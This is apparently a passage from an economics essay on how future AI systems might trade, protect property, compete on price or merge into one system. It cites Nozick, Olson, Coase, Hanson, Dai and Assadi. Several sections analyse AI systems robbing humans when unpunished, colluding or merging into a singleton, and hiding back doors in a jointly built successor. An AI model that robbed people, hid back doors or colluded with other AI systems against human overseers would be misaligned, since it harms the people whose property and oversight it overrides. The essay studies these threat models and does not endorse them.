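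In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined people who have no state and pay private agencies to protect them. When clients of two agencies quarrel, the agencies may fight. If one usually wins, the other's clients switch to it. If each wins near its own base, people move or switch agencies until each agency has its own territory. If the two are evenly matched, they eventually stop fighting and agree to accept a common judge's rulings. In all three cases, nearly everyone in an area ends up under one system of enforcement, which Nozick called a dominant protective association.

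Similar pressures could act on AI systems, because they would have reason to prefer a stronger protector to a weaker one. But Nozick's agencies mostly behave well because he was asking how a state could arise without violating anyone's rights, and an AI protector might have no scruples.

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson explained why a bandit might limit what he takes. A roving bandit takes everything and leaves, while a stationary bandit settles down and takes a regular share. Suppose people produce 100 units a period when they expect to keep everything, and 1 unit less for each percentage point they expect to lose. A roving bandit surprises them and takes 100 units, after which they produce nothing. A stationary bandit gets the most each period by taking half. People then produce 50 units, and he gets 25 every period. If his discount factor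 is above 0.75, this is worth more to him than 100 units once.

A stationary bandit also has reason to keep other bandits out. If spending 10 units a period on guards raised production by half, he would collect 37.5 units and have 27.5 left after paying the guards, up from 25. His subjects would keep 37.5 instead of 25. So B might be better off under a greedy protector than under none, provided the protector didn't take over its factory.

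### The institutions that Hadfield and Koh describe

Human markets rely on all these methods, but they also have courts. Hadfield and Koh think AI agents will need their own institutions to structure transactions and settle disputes, starting with a reliable way to identify each agent. Legal identity became important when trade and cities grew and people no longer dealt only with their neighbours. In ancient Athens, only registered citizens could own land or use the courts. Registering a firm also makes others willing to sign contracts with it, because they know they can sue it.

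Enforcement also requires deciding who pays when an agent does harm. One option is to register every agent to a person or company that is liable for whatever it does. Hadfield and Koh see a difficulty in this, because the law seldom holds people liable for things they could neither foresee nor prevent, and users increasingly give agents very general instructions. Another option is to make the agent itself a legal person, like a corporation. It would then need its own assets that a court could seize. Governments might also license agents for risky work such as finance, or let them trade only on approved platforms.

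These proposals are for agents in a human economy. A and B have no human owner to answer for them, so they would need the second arrangement and someone able to seize a dam.

The AI systems could enforce property and contracts together. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* describes law as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is being robbed. If there are ten equally strong systems and one attacks another, it faces nine opponents instead of one. A would-be robber has to persuade most of the group to change sides at once, and any system it approaches can report it. The members don't have to be human or kind for this to work. But if three systems are as strong as all the others combined, they will find it much easier to organise a takeover.

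### Who would count as an owner

Robin Hanson thinks that if AI systems did set up such an order, it could protect what people own. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell and mainly needs the locals to respect property. Hanson argues that if robots keep the peace with us by the same law they use among themselves, our savings should buy us a "comfortable if not central place" in their world.

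In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Matthew Barnett (2024) argues that legal freedoms would let AI systems that have their own goals pursue them openly and within the law. He expects people to become economically obsolete but to keep enough property to retire comfortably.

The most detailed defence is *The case for AI property rights*, by Guive Assadi, who works at a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't seize the roughly $1 trillion of private and local wealth in Alaska. They could change the constitution, and would win a war. His main answer is that everyone else would wonder who was next, and would stop working and investing. He argues that AI systems that owned property would have the same reason not to rob people, even if people no longer did any useful work. He accepts that the argument fails if a single AI system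 quickly overtakes everyone else, because it would have nobody to reassure.

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that there would be many rival AI systems. Even if there were, they argue, the systems could respect one another's property and ignore ours, just as people who respect one another's property don't consider a man a thief for taking eggs from a hen in his barn. They also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. They can't say when the humans there would take over, but they are fairly sure that it would happen. *On Owning Galaxies* likewise argues that people would have no part in agreements among AI systems.

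### Whether robbing the weak frightens the strong

The two sides disagree about what other AI systems would conclude if one of them robbed people. Even a small added risk of being robbed in turn could deter a patient system. Suppose a system earns 1 unit a period and has a discount factor of 0.99, so that its future is worth 100 units. Robbing people would raise its income by 5% for good, but might also make other systems more likely to rob it of everything. The robbery stops being worthwhile once it adds about a 1 in 2,000 chance per period of losing everything. If people owned so much that robbing them would double the system's income, it would accept an added chance of up to about 1 in 100 per period. The mice in Yudkowsky and Soares's city own most of the property, while Hanson's retirees hold a small share of a very rich world, so the retirees are a less tempting target.

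If the danger doesn't rise at all, though, even a tiny gain is enough. Assadi's historical cases are weaker evidence on this than he suggests. He cites War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921, and says in a 2026 interview on the podcast AXRP that industrial output fell by 80% under it. But the Bolsheviks took property from the people who grew the grain and ran the factories. That alone could have made output collapse, and taking property from people who produce nothing couldn't have the same effect.

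Assadi also argues that Andrew Jackson's expulsion of the Cherokees, in breach of treaties, harmed the United States because other tribes then found it harder to take American offers seriously. He doesn't claim that white Americans began to fear for their own farms. The strong can evidently trust one another for a long time while robbing the weak. In the slave states, for example, courts that treated people as property also enforced contracts between slaveholders, and banks accepted slaves as security for loans.

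They had a clear line between those the law protected and those it didn't, and *Might law save us from uncaring AI* treats such a line as the main danger. With a clear line, would-be robbers know who will join them, and the robbery looks like a special case that needn't happen again. The essay concludes that people would be safer among many kinds of robots and robot-human mixtures, all under one law. Barnett similarly expects no neat division by intelligence. Smarter systems need more computing power, so many AI systems would be only as clever as their work required, and some no cleverer than a person. There would still be a very clear line between those made of flesh and those that aren't.

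Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi for AXRP, suggests a different line, between those who produce something and those who don't. A weak AI system that still did useful work could support robbing people without expecting to be next. Assadi replies that today's useful system will one day be obsolete and will want to keep its savings, so it should fear any rule that lets others rob the useless. This is a good reply as long as AI systems keep improving and older ones can't upgrade. If they can, Assadi asks why people couldn't upgrade too. Filan thinks AI systems would be much easier to improve than people, because engineers can record their training and inspect their artificial neurons.

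AI systems might also be able to trust each other without relying on how they had treated anyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares think two systems could inspect each other's minds, or jointly build a third that both trusted. Assadi answers that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and that one of the two could hide a back door in the third. If he is right, past behaviour remains useful evidence, but B would still learn more from how A had treated other chipmakers than from how it had treated people.

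The premise therefore seems too strong as a general rule, but it could hold in some circumstances. If people and AI systems owned shares in the same companies, and the same registers and courts protected both, a robber would have to tamper with records that other AI systems relied on. That would be alarming in a way that taking eggs from hens is not, because hens don't own shares alongside people. The protection would be weaker if AI systems kept separate records, and A and B might do so from the start, since no human owns any part of either.

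### When the weaker side still produces something

*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) reaches a hopeful conclusion without assuming that AI systems care about precedent. It models a superintelligence that wants zinc for paperclips and gives no weight to human welfare. If a government can credibly threaten to punish theft, the superintelligence buys the zinc. The paper then considers three situations in which the government lacks this power.

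| Situation | If the superintelligence is patient | If it is impatient | What people must still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can move to a rival superintelligence | It takes a limited share | It takes everything, and people move | Produce zinc, and be able to take some of their production with them |
| It has no rivals | It taxes them | It takes everything, and output falls for good | Produce more zinc when they can keep some |
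| It has only one chance to take anything | It pays in advance | It ignores them | Be able to produce a surplus, and hold it back until paid |

When people can move to a rival, a superintelligence's choice between taking a limited share and taking everything resembles the choice between honest trade and theft. Suppose taking everything brings in 5 units once and 1 unit a period afterwards, while taking a limited share brings in 2 units every period. The limited share is worth more if the discount factor is above (5 − 2)/(5 − 1), or 0.75. At 0.9, the limited share is worth 20 units and taking everything is worth 14. Thompson assumes that the rival will take less than the local superintelligence would, but the model doesn't show that competition would make it do so.

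The same formula applies when the superintelligence has no rivals, except that output falls because people lose the incentive to work, as in Olson's stationary bandit model. Thompson expects a superintelligence, which needn't age, to be patient enough to tax people rather than rob them.

When the superintelligence has only one chance to take anything, people can make just enough zinc to live on, because it can't steal zinc they haven't made. The superintelligence must then either ignore them or pay now for zinc that they will deliver later. If a completed trade is worth 10 units to it and the next best use of its time is worth 8, it pays in advance as long as its discount factor is at least 0.8.

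People get the highest payoff in Thompson's model both in ordinary trade and when the superintelligence pays in advance, which contradicts Thompson's claim that they do worse in each successive situation. The payoff from advance payment is that high partly because the game ends when people deliver the zinc. A real superintelligence could collect the zinc and then take back its payment, unless people had already used it up.

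All three situations depend on people producing something that the superintelligence can't get more cheaply itself. Thompson defends this assumption by appealing to comparative advantage, since a superintelligence might have better uses for its computing power than making zinc. But if it could run the mines with cheap copies and robots, stealing them might bring in 3 units per period afterwards instead of 1. Theft would then be better for it than a limited share of 2 units, however patient it was. Its patience therefore protects people only while its share of what they produce is worth more to it than the mines would be without them.

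Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient superintelligence with no use for anything people have. It would have little reason to rob people but might still poison their air. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, though it isn't clear what they could pay with.

The model fits B better than it fits people who have become obsolete. B still makes chips, and if it knows things about chipmaking that A can't copy, it can slow production whenever A takes too much. It could also try to move its business to a rival of A's, though it would have to leave the factory behind.

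## Whether many AI systems would merge into one

If A and B became one system, they would need no courts, escrow or protector between them. The merged system could move chips from the factory to the dam simply by deciding to. Companies move goods between their own departments this way, and economists have a theory of when it makes sense.

### Why firms exist

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) notes that economists expect workers to move to wherever pay is higher, but that workers usually change departments within a company because a manager orders them to. He asks why managers are needed if prices can coordinate production.

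Coase answers that using a market has costs. Buyers must find out prices and negotiate a separate contract for each deal. Long-term contracts are hard to write because a buyer often doesn't yet know exactly what it will want. An employer avoids much of this with a single contract, in which the worker agrees to follow instructions within certain limits.

Managing has costs too. As a firm grows, its managers make more mistakes about where resources would be most useful, especially if the work is varied or spread over many places. A firm therefore grows until organising one more task inside it costs as much as paying an outsider to do it.

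Suppose buying any task costs 5 units, while the first task a firm organises itself costs 1 unit, the next costs 2, and so on. The firm will organise five tasks and buy the rest. If AI cuts the cost of buying a task to 2, the firm shrinks to two tasks. If AI instead cuts the cost of organising to a quarter, the firm grows to 20 tasks. If both costs fall by half, it stays the same size. Coase saw that the telephone could also make firms larger or smaller, since it made it easier both to run a distant branch and to deal with a distant supplier.

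Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity*, expect AI agents to make markets much cheaper to use. Agents could learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that others keep them at very low cost. They could also hold many negotiations at once and start them early, for example by bargaining in January 2026 over a rental for the summer of 2027. Coase's theory implies that, if nothing else changed, firms would buy more of what they need on the market and do less of the work in-house.

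Some costs of using markets might rise, though. Shahidi and colleagues point out that employers get too many applications when applying takes no effort, and that sellers may deliberately make prices harder to compare. Many economists once expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but it largely failed to.

Shahidi and colleagues also set superintelligence aside and discuss agents that work for people. A and B would themselves have to guard their deliveries and punish cheating. Coase observed that a sales tax makes firms larger, because it applies to purchases but not to transfers inside a firm. The need to guard against a trading partner would also make firms larger.

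### One goal, many copies

AI might reduce the cost of organising work inside a company even more than the cost of buying it from outside. Human employees have their own goals, so companies spend a lot on supervising them and still get shirking and office politics. Wei Dai (2019), a computer engineer, argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that a company would avoid nearly all of this if its workers were AI systems that shared the chief executive's aims. Companies now stop growing when the difficulty of coordinating people outweighs the benefits of size. Without that difficulty, Dai sees no efficiency reason why copies of one system shouldn't control everything.

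One advantage he lists comes from merging monopolies in different industries. Suppose A is the only seller of power, which costs it 4 a unit to generate. B is the only chipmaker and uses one unit of power per chip, with no other costs. The number of chips other systems buy is 20 minus the price, so at a price of 12 they buy 8.

If A and B stay separate, A earns most by selling power at 12. B then does best by selling 4 chips at 16, and together they make a profit of 48. If they merge, the factory gets power at its marginal cost of 4, which is the cost of producing one more unit. The merged system then sells 8 chips at 12 and makes 64, and buyers gain from the lower price. But A and B could get the same result without merging if B paid A a fixed fee and then bought its power at 4. The extra profit is a reason to merge only if they can't negotiate or enforce such a contract.

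Dai's argument also covers only the costs that arise when people want different things. Even a manager with perfectly loyal staff can send resources to the wrong place.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, reaches a conclusion similar to Dai's by considering competition between copies. Brain emulations are hypothetical programs that imitate a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. Shulman calls a group of them a superorganism if each member is willing to be deleted to further the group's aims. Such a group could save a copy at its most alert, run it for one short task, delete it and start again from the saved version. It could also try training methods on thousands of copies and keep only the copies that did best. In a fiercely competitive market, even a modest advantage would let superorganisms outbid emulations that cared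 about their own survival.

In *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, a talk from the same year, Shulman applied the argument to intelligent software in general. Language models already work a little like this, since each new conversation starts from the same saved weights.

Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that sharing values has drawbacks. In nature and in human organisations, small units such as a brain or a team share values much more closely than species or nations do. Copies with different jobs would learn different things, and there may be no easy way to combine what they learned in one mind. He also thinks property and contracts could provide most of the same gains. For example, a copy could agree before it exists that its life will end when it can no longer pay for its computing. He says Shulman has shown at most that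 organisations of emulations might be somewhat larger than ours.

Hanson's point about learning is serious. A copy that gets 1% better at its job every day is 2.7 times as productive after 100 days, while a copy that returns to its saved state every night never improves. AI systems may be able to avoid part of this dilemma, because engineers can train one model on records of what many copies did. *AGIs as collectives* predicts that people will copy a successful system many times and connect the copies so that they can share knowledge. Hanson's point about contracts is less relevant to A and B, who have nobody to enforce contracts.

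So a very large group of copies acting as one system seems quite possible. But A and B aren't copies of each other, and they start with different goals.

### Merging by agreement

AI systems with different goals could still merge into one. In *trade or merge?*, an email to a discussion list, Dai (2008) describes how two AI systems could build a third that maximises a weighted average of their goals, and then hand over everything they own to it. Companies that merge still have to keep their employees in line, but the two systems would only have to check their successor once, while they were building it. Dai concludes that any society of AI systems might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

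The weighted average comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Its first main assumption is that A, B and the successor all rank gambles by expected utility, which means scoring each outcome and averaging the scores, weighted by probability. The second is that the successor is indifferent between two options whenever A and B both are.

Suppose an option gives A an expected score of a and B an expected score of b. By the assumption about indifference, the successor's own score can depend only on a and b. Now suppose a coin toss decides between two options. A's expected score is then the average of its scores for the two options, and the same is true of B and of the successor. So whenever a and b are averages, the successor's score must be an average too, and this holds for any odds, not just a fair coin. Only a formula of the form

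v × a + w × b + a constant

has this property. If the successor also favours anything that helps one founder without hurting the other, both weights, v and w, must be positive.

Other rules that sound fair can lead to choices that neither founder wants. Suppose the successor scores each outcome by how much the worse-off founder gets. One option gives A 10 and B 0, and another does the reverse. The successor scores both options at 0, so it also scores a coin toss between them at 0 and prefers to give each founder a guaranteed 1. But both founders would prefer the coin toss, which gives each 5 on average.

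The theorem doesn't set the weights, so A and B would have to bargain over them. Suppose that A wants to prove theorems and B wants to map stars, and that each system's utility is the square root of the units of computing used on its goal. If they stay separate, A has 64 units to use on its goal, B has 16, and they spend another 20 guarding against each other. A merged system could use all 100 on the two goals. If they split the 20 saved units equally, A's goal gets 74 units and B's gets 26. The merged system will choose this split if it gives A's goal about 1.7 times the weight of B's. A's goal gets the larger weight because A would do better without a deal, whether or not proving theorems matters more than mapping stars.

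A merger could also have prevented the war over the mine, in which B attacked because a software upgrade would soon make A strong enough to break its promises. If A had handed everything over to a successor with fixed weights, A would no longer have existed to demand more. This may be a better reason for rivals to merge than saving on contracts.

In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argues that AI systems able to merge would have no reason to use law to keep peace among themselves. Hanson hopes that the same law would protect people's savings, but if Dai is right, it would not.

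### Obstacles to a merger

Dai thinks that checking a new system during its construction would be much easier than proving which code an existing one runs. This is plausible for a program that engineers write line by line. But if the new system were a neural network, A and B would have to train it to have exactly the goal they had agreed on and then confirm that they had succeeded, and AI developers can't reliably do either today. A or B might also hide a back door in the new system, as Assadi objected.

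Instead of building a successor, a group of systems could all rewrite themselves to share one goal. Dai suggests they might need a trusted third party to verify the change. If so, the process could stop when only two groups were left, because no third party would remain to check them.

The founders also have reasons to cheat before a merger. Since the weights depend on what each would have without a deal, each could gain by arming before they negotiate. One might also hold back resources. Suppose B secretly keeps 10 units of computing and uses them to map stars. The successor divides the remaining 90 in the agreed proportions, so star maps get about 33 units in total instead of 26. If the successor found out, it would give star maps only 16 of its own units, because that division now serves its goal best. This would cancel B's gain, though a hidden army would be harder to deal with.

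Some goals may not fit on a common scale. If A has an absolute rule against deceiving anyone, no number of proved theorems would make a lie acceptable to it. Dai's example is a system that lets people shut it down or change how it works, which seemingly couldn't merge with one that doesn't. Indexical goals, which refer to the system that holds them, are another problem. If A wants to prove theorems itself, a successor's proofs are worth nothing to it.

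Founders may also disagree about the facts. Suppose A thinks next year has an 80% chance of being wet, and B thinks it has an 80% chance of being dry. For simplicity, suppose each now values every unit of computing equally. They could split 100 units evenly between their goals whatever happens. But both would prefer a bet that gives A's goal 80 units in a wet year and 20 in a dry one, with the rest going to B's goal. Each would then expect their own goal to get 68 units on average, instead of 50.

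Dai suggests the successor should average the founders' beliefs as well as their goals. It would then think wet and dry years were equally likely and see no advantage in a bet that both founders want. The founders could write the bet into its design, but the weight it gives each founder's goals would then depend on the weather.

Together, these obstacles make a complete and permanent merger look less attractive than Dai suggests, though still possible. A and B might prefer to build a joint system to control the dam and the factory, and keep their other resources separate.

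### What a single system would find difficult

In his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that much of the knowledge an economy needs is local and scattered among many people, and that no central authority could gather it. One person knows that a machine is overheating, and another knows that a road has flooded. Prices let people respond to events they don't know about. If a copper mine floods, the price of copper rises, and buyers everywhere use less of it.

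This would be less of a problem for AI systems, because copies can send each other far more information than people can. But the centre still has to read what they send. If a million copies each send a page of notes a minute, it has to read a million pages a minute or ignore most of them. *Economy of Minds* makes the same criticism of having one AI agent direct all the others.

Distance also limits central control. Light takes about 0.07 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth, which is fast enough to run most things at a dam from that far away. It takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are, and more than four years to reach the nearest star. Shulman thinks that systems would have to form a singleton before they dispersed in space, because forming one afterwards would be infeasible.

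Distant copies wouldn't need constant instructions as long as they kept the same goals. To counter drift in those goals, Shulman proposes replacing each copy with a fresh one from the same saved state, which works only if somebody carries it out. A colony around another star could change its goals and have at least four years to act on them before anyone on Earth found out.

### Prices inside a single system

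If A and B merged, the new system would still have to divide its resources. Suppose it has 100 units of computing. Using x units to prove theorems is worth 10√x, and using y units to design chips is worth 20√y. The numbers match the earlier example of power for a factory and data centres, so the best division is again 20 units for theorems and 80 for chip design, and one more unit would add about 1.12 in either use. Economists call this figure the shadow price of computing, though nobody actually pays it. Another part of the system should free up a unit of computing if doing so means giving up something worth less than 1.12.

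In the 1930s the economist Oskar Lange argued that a socialist planner could find such prices by trial and error. The planner announces a price, and each manager asks for the amount at which one more unit would be worth exactly that price. The planner raises the price if the managers together ask for more than is available and lowers it if they ask for less.

| Announced price | Units for theorems | Units for chip design | Total |
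|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 25 | 100 | 125 |
| 1.25 | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| 1.12 | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The planner finds the best division without learning the two formulas. Hayek objected that conditions change constantly, so a planner's prices would always be out of date. His objection is weaker against a computer that can adjust its prices thousands of times a second.

Computer scientists have also proposed using markets to organise computers. According to CommerceNet, a survey traces the idea to 1968, when Ivan Sutherland auctioned time on a shared computer. *Markets and Computation* (1988), by Mark Miller and Eric Drexler, proposed using trade and prices to organise computation in large systems. Their companion paper, *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management*, suggested auctioning processor time and letting programs negotiate for storage. Data that no program would pay for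 would eventually disappear.

*Economy of Minds*, a recent version of this idea, used auctions to decide which agent would control a task. The highest bidder takes the next step and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. Suppose one agent pays 2 units to act first. Another then bids 5 to take over, finishes the task and gets a reward of 8. Each makes 3 units, although only the second gets the reward. Agents also pay rent. The system removes those that run out of money and adds new ones by modifying successful agents or correcting failed ones.

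The researchers tested how much each part mattered on a set of financial questions.

| Version | Mean score | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| Without the auction | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| Without modified versions of successful agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| Without corrected versions of failed agents | 26.0% | 40.0% |
| One agent with all the tools | 45.0% | 45.0% |

The auction mattered least. Without it, the group still did slightly better on average than the single agent, so most of the benefit seems to have come from improving and replacing agents.

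*Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), Harvard's own account of the project, reports that a group of agents got 57% on a set of maths problems, compared with 52% for a single agent built on the same language model. But 57% was the group's best run, and its mean was 44%. Even that mean is fairly good, because the group's agents could write only short answers. The researchers plan to test whether a group beats a stronger single model that uses the same amount of computing.

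*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) gives better evidence that pricing itself helps. Agents that all ran on the same small Gemini model were more accurate, at a similar cost, when auctions assigned the work than when a model with written instructions did.

In *Economy of Minds*, the researchers set the rules and used the agents' money only to keep score. When buyers have separate owners, a buyer can gain by understating how much it values what it buys. Suppose the theorem prover and the chip designer are separate systems that buy computing from a third, which sets its price by Lange's method. If the chip designer acted as if computing were worth only 15√y to it, it would get 69 units instead of 80, but the price would fall from 1.12 to 0.90. After paying, it would be about 15 units of value better off, while the three systems together would lose about 2. A department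 of a merged system would have no reason to do this, because its goal would be to increase the value to the whole system, not its own profit.

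## How AI sellers would compete on price

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, haven't merged, property is secure, and both make chips to sell to other AI systems. Neither can take anything by force, so each has to offer buyers a better deal than the other.

In 1883 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand worked out that when sellers of identical products compete only on price, two sellers are enough to push the price down to marginal cost. Suppose a chip costs systems A and B 1.00 unit of energy each to make, and buyers always choose the cheaper seller. If both charge 2.00, they share the buyers. If A charges 1.99, it gets all of them and nearly doubles its profit, but B can then take them back at 1.98. At any price above 1.00, at least one seller has a reason to undercut the other, so the price falls to 1.00 and neither makes a profit.

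If A's cost is 0.90, A can take the whole market by charging just under B's cost of 1.00, keeping nearly 0.10 on every chip. Buyers pay roughly what the second-cheapest seller's chips cost to make, so they gain little from A's efficiency. If A got its cost down to 0.80, its profit per chip would double and the price would hardly move. The price would fall if B copied A's methods, which gives A another reason to keep them secret.

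Real sellers don't always follow this theory. *The Size of the Cost Asymmetry and Bertrand Competition* (2009) found that prices in laboratory markets were further from the predicted level when the two sellers' costs were closer together. This may be because a seller with a tiny cost advantage gains little by driving its rival out.

Sellers can also make a profit if they don't know each other's costs, according to a proof cited in *Bertrand competition in markets with fixed costs* (Saporiti and Coloma, 2009). Suppose each seller's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and a buyer will pay up to 1. A seller with a cost of 0.50 does best to charge 0.75 if it has one rival, and 0.55 if it has nine. AI systems that let each other read their programs might reveal their costs and lose this profit.

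Bertrand's result also requires each seller to be able to supply every buyer. Suppose 100 buyers each want one chip and will pay up to 3, a chip costs 1 to make, and A and B can make only 60 each. If both charged 1, A could raise its price to 3 and still sell to the 40 buyers that B can't supply, for a profit of 80. Undercutting therefore stops at about 2.33, where selling 60 chips also earns 80. Below that price, a seller earns more by returning to 3, and the undercutting starts again. As long as chips and electricity are scarce, AI sellers may often be unable to supply every buyer.

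### When the first copy is the expensive one

Making a second chip takes almost as much energy as making the first, but a program only has to be trained once. Shahidi and colleagues point out that training a model has high fixed costs, while running agents on it has mostly variable costs. Suppose that training a program to check proofs takes 100 units of energy, each check then takes 1 unit, and buyers want 100 proofs checked at any price up to 3. A single seller would spend 200 units, or 2 per proof. If A and B both trained a program, they would undercut each other until the price was 1, and neither would recover the 100 units spent on training.

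The outcome depends on whether sellers set a price before or after they train. If they set it first, one seller can charge 2, serve everybody and break even. A rival that offered 1.99 would win all the business but lose 1 unit. Saporiti and Coloma report this break-even result from earlier work on markets where a firm can still avoid its fixed cost. If training comes first, a second system will foresee that the price would drop to 1 if both competed, so it won't train a program. The first can then charge 3 and make a profit of 100.

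The proof-checking market is a natural monopoly, meaning one seller can supply it more cheaply than two or more. Saporiti and Coloma find that, roughly speaking, several sellers can share a market at stable prices only if it isn't a natural monopoly. Two proof checkers might coexist, for instance, if each used much more energy per proof as its data centre filled up.

Experience could make concentration worse. Hadfield and Koh describe a feedback loop in which AI agents produce training data as they work, improve, and pass the improvement on to every copy in the firm. If a seller's cost per proof falls by 20% each time its total output doubles, a seller that has checked 800 proofs pays about half as much per proof as one that has checked 100. A newcomer would have to sell at a loss for a long time to catch up, and might never do so.

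Sellers could still recover their training costs in other ways. A could train a program that checks a kind of proof B's program can't, or keep its methods secret. It could also charge a subscription. If ten buyers each paid 10 units in advance and then 1 unit per proof, A would cover its costs, and buyers would still submit proofs that were worth checking at 1 unit but not at 2. Shahidi and colleagues expect that advertisements might pay for some of the agents people use, but A would gain little by showing advertisements to B.

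The prices of today's AI services are partial evidence of how AI sellers would compete on price. According to Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*, the price of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5 on a standard test of knowledge fell from $20 per million tokens (pieces of words) in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test.

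Competition should push prices down once several sellers can match an older model. Prices have fallen, but so have costs, as chips improved and small models caught up with older large ones, so the lower prices don't show that profit margins shrank. Figures that DeepSeek published in March 2025 give more direct evidence about margins. The company estimated that one day of computing cost it about $87,000, and that it would have earned about $562,000 if it had charged the full list price of its R1 model for everything. Its real income was much lower, because it charged less for another model and gave a lot of service away. Still, its list price was more than six times its running cost, and so well above marginal cost, even though DeepSeek was known for low prices.

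Prices also fell less for the best models. Anthropic charged the same for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as it had for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, although the newer model was much more capable. So the evidence from those years fits a market with high fixed costs and unequal products better than Bertrand's model of identical sellers.

### Workers that sellers can copy

If sellers can copy a worker, the price of that worker's labour should also fall towards marginal cost. Robin Hanson makes this argument in *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book about an economy of brain emulations. He chose emulations partly because he expected ordinary AI to take centuries, but his argument applies to any capable worker that is cheap to copy.

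Suppose renting the hardware for a copy costs 1 unit an hour, and a copy earns 3. Anyone who makes another copy gains 2 units an hour, so people or AI systems keep making them. Each new copy adds less output than the one before, because all of them share the same land, mines and dams. In the table, output is 60 times the square root of the number of copies, and each copy earns what one more copy would add.

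| Copies | Pay per copy | Total output | Paid to copies | Left for owners of land and energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 600 | 300 | 300 |
| 400 | 1.5 | 1,200 | 600 | 600 |
| 900 | 1 | 1,800 | 900 | 900 |

Copying stops at 900 copies, when a copy earns only enough to pay for its hardware. By then output has tripled, and so has the income of whoever owns the land and energy. Hardware owners also gain for a while. If only 400 computers exist, their owners can charge 1.5 units for an hour of computer time that costs 1 to provide, but competition brings the rent back to 1 once factories have built enough computers. The owner of a dam keeps the gains because nobody can add more river valleys.

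Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* applies similar reasoning to AI in general. The number of AI workers can grow at least as fast as factories can make hardware, so pay falls unless other capital or technology keeps up. Hardware may also get cheaper, and Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* finds that wages can eventually fall as fast as computer prices. In the example, if the price of hardware fell to 0.5 units an hour, 3,600 copies would earn 0.5 each, and the owners of land and energy would receive 1,800 units.

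Hardware is only part of Hanson's formula for pay. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, he adds the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get two good workers to compete. If training costs 90,000 units and 900 copies each work 1,000 hours, training adds only 0.1 units to hourly pay. The requirement for two competitors comes from Bertrand's model of price competition. If one seller owns every trained copy, it can hold back copies and charge more, and a rival may not want to pay for training if competition would prevent it from recovering the expense.

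A copy must also cover the cost of its hardware while it rests. If it works for 8 hours and rests for 16, it needs three hours of hardware time for each hour of work, so it would break even only at a wage three times the hourly cost of hardware. Hanson expects most emulations to be copies that do a short job and then end, which avoids this cost. An AI system that doesn't need rest would avoid it too.

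Hanson assumes, in a passage that Econlib quotes from the book, that enough workers are willing to copy themselves and that they haven't organised to avoid competing. The first assumption requires only a few willing workers. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) describes a hypothetical contract lawyer who makes copies as long as she thinks their lives would be worth living. A few lawyers like her are enough to bring pay down to the lowest wage that any of them will accept, and many of the lawyers left in work may be copies of one person. Lenders would speed this up, because workers who accept low pay are the most likely to repay a loan for their own hardware.

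The second assumption could easily fail. Hanson notes that a family of copies might decide centrally how many to make, and rival families might also keep prices above cost. A legal minimum wage could also stop the fall in prices, but io9 reports that Hanson warns businesses would evade it with hidden copies, and places with high minimum wages would lose out to places without them. A million copies of one mind may also think too much alike for creative work, so a different mind could still earn more.

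The surplus goes to the owners of land and energy whether the copies own themselves or are someone's property, as with the machines in Korinek's model. The economist Bryan Caplan writes in a post on Econlib that he and Hanson both expect people to live well above subsistence because they will own land, capital and many robots. That outcome depends on people keeping what they own.

### Buyers that compare every price

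Human shoppers often overpay because comparing prices is tedious. AI buyers could check every seller before every purchase, and Hadfield and Koh expect easier searching to intensify competition. But price differences persisted even after the internet made comparison easier. Shahidi and colleagues think this may be partly because people became more productive, which made their time more valuable. An AI buyer with spare computing power may be able to compare prices without giving up more valuable work.

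They also note that easier searching can raise prices when products differ. Suppose systems A and B sell different chips that each cost 1 to make. Half of all buyers value A's chip at 6 and B's at 3, and the other half value them the other way round. If buyers can't tell which chip suits them, each chip is worth 4.5 to them on average, so the sellers undercut each other down to 1. If buyers can tell, each seller can charge 6, because winning the other half would mean cutting its price below 3, which would earn it less. Better-informed buyers get chips that suit them better but keep none of the benefit, at least until a third system copies one of the designs.

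AI systems might also haggle over each sale, since haggling takes them little time. Suppose A is the only seller of a chip that costs it 1, and three buyers value the chip at 2, 3 and 4. If A has to post one price, its best choice is 3, which sells two chips for a total profit of 4 and leaves one buyer without a chip. If A can instead get each buyer to pay nearly what the chip is worth to them, it sells three chips for a profit of almost 6, but the buyers gain almost nothing. Buyers would therefore try to hide how much they want the chip. With two identical sellers, haggling would be harmless, because every buyer could threaten to go to the other seller.

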